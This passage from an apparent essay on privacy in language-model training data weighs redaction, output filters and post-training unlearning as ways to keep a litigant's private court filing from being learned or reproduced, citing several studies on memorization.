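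Redaction removes only the sensitive details. The proof by Brown and colleagues depends on the learning program being unable to distinguish useful details from useless ones. A person can often make that distinction, and knows that a model doesn't need a litigant's home address to learn how lawyers write motions. Redacting the address would therefore barely reduce the model's general ability.

Private details are hard to find in billions of documents. Software can recognise a Social Security number by its format, but a diagnosis may be an ordinary word, or a court filing may describe only the symptoms. Replacing the party's name with "Plaintiff" removes the direct link between the person and the illness, but the case number might still connect them. Ramesh and colleagues say, citing several studies, that simple anonymization doesn't protect people enough. Redaction can also be combined with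 private training, as when VaultGemma's developers filtered out some personal information before training the model.

Removing one person's data can also expose someone else's, as Borkar and colleagues found with e-mail addresses that each appeared once. A developer who handles removal requests one at a time would therefore need to test the model again after each retraining.

### Blocking the output

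An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. One kind compares the answer with the training data and blocks long matches. Another looks for personal information, such as phone numbers, wherever it came from.

A filter that blocks only exact matches is easy to get around, because a model can change a few words and produce a near-copy with the same meaning. In a 2023 paper, Ippolito and colleagues argued that preventing verbatim memorization therefore gives "a false sense of privacy". According to Xiong and colleagues, they detect near-copies by edit distance, much as deduplication software does. A filter could use the same rule, but it would also block more harmless text and might, for example, block every standard certificate of service in a court filing.

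Even a good filter for near-copies would miss a short answer that names the diagnosis. A filter for health information might catch it, but it would need to distinguish a private litigant's illness from a public figure's well-known one.

Filters also don't remove anything from the model. Hartmann and colleagues note that filters may work when people can reach a model only through the company's service. Anyone who can download the weights can run the model without the filter.

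A filter that checks text against the training data can reveal what is in that data. Suppose the party pastes a paragraph from the motion into a chatbot and asks it to repeat the text. If the filter blocks this paragraph but allows similar paragraphs from new motions, the party has strong evidence that the developer holds a copy. This could work even if the model had learned nothing from the motion.

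### Unlearning after training

Unlearning is an attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on a document. Retraining from scratch without the document achieves this, but takes far too much compute to be practical for removing one document from a large model. A less compute-intensive method is to train the model for some extra steps that raise its loss on the document, while also training on other text to preserve its general abilities.

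It would be hard to check whether unlearning had worked for a document seen once. If the model couldn't reproduce the filing before unlearning, its failure to do so afterwards isn't evidence that unlearning worked. Unlearning should raise the loss on the filing to what it would have been if the model had never trained on it. After one exposure, that may be only about 0.02 per token higher than the current loss, and the developer usually can't measure it for a single document. Raising the loss too far could reveal that someone had tried to erase the filing.

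A developer could instead test an unlearning method on a group of documents, using matched pairs like those of Banaei and colleagues. The developer would insert one document from each pair into the training data, unlearn all the inserted documents, and then check whether their average loss still differed from that of their counterparts. This test could show that the method works on average, but the model could still retain one unusually well-memorized filing. There seems to be little published evidence of this kind for documents that a large model saw only once.

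Later training could also undo the unlearning, much as it caused assisted memorization in the experiments by Borkar and colleagues. A developer who has made a model unlearn the filing would therefore need to test the model again after each update. The developer would also need to remove the filing from the corpus so that the next model doesn't train on it.
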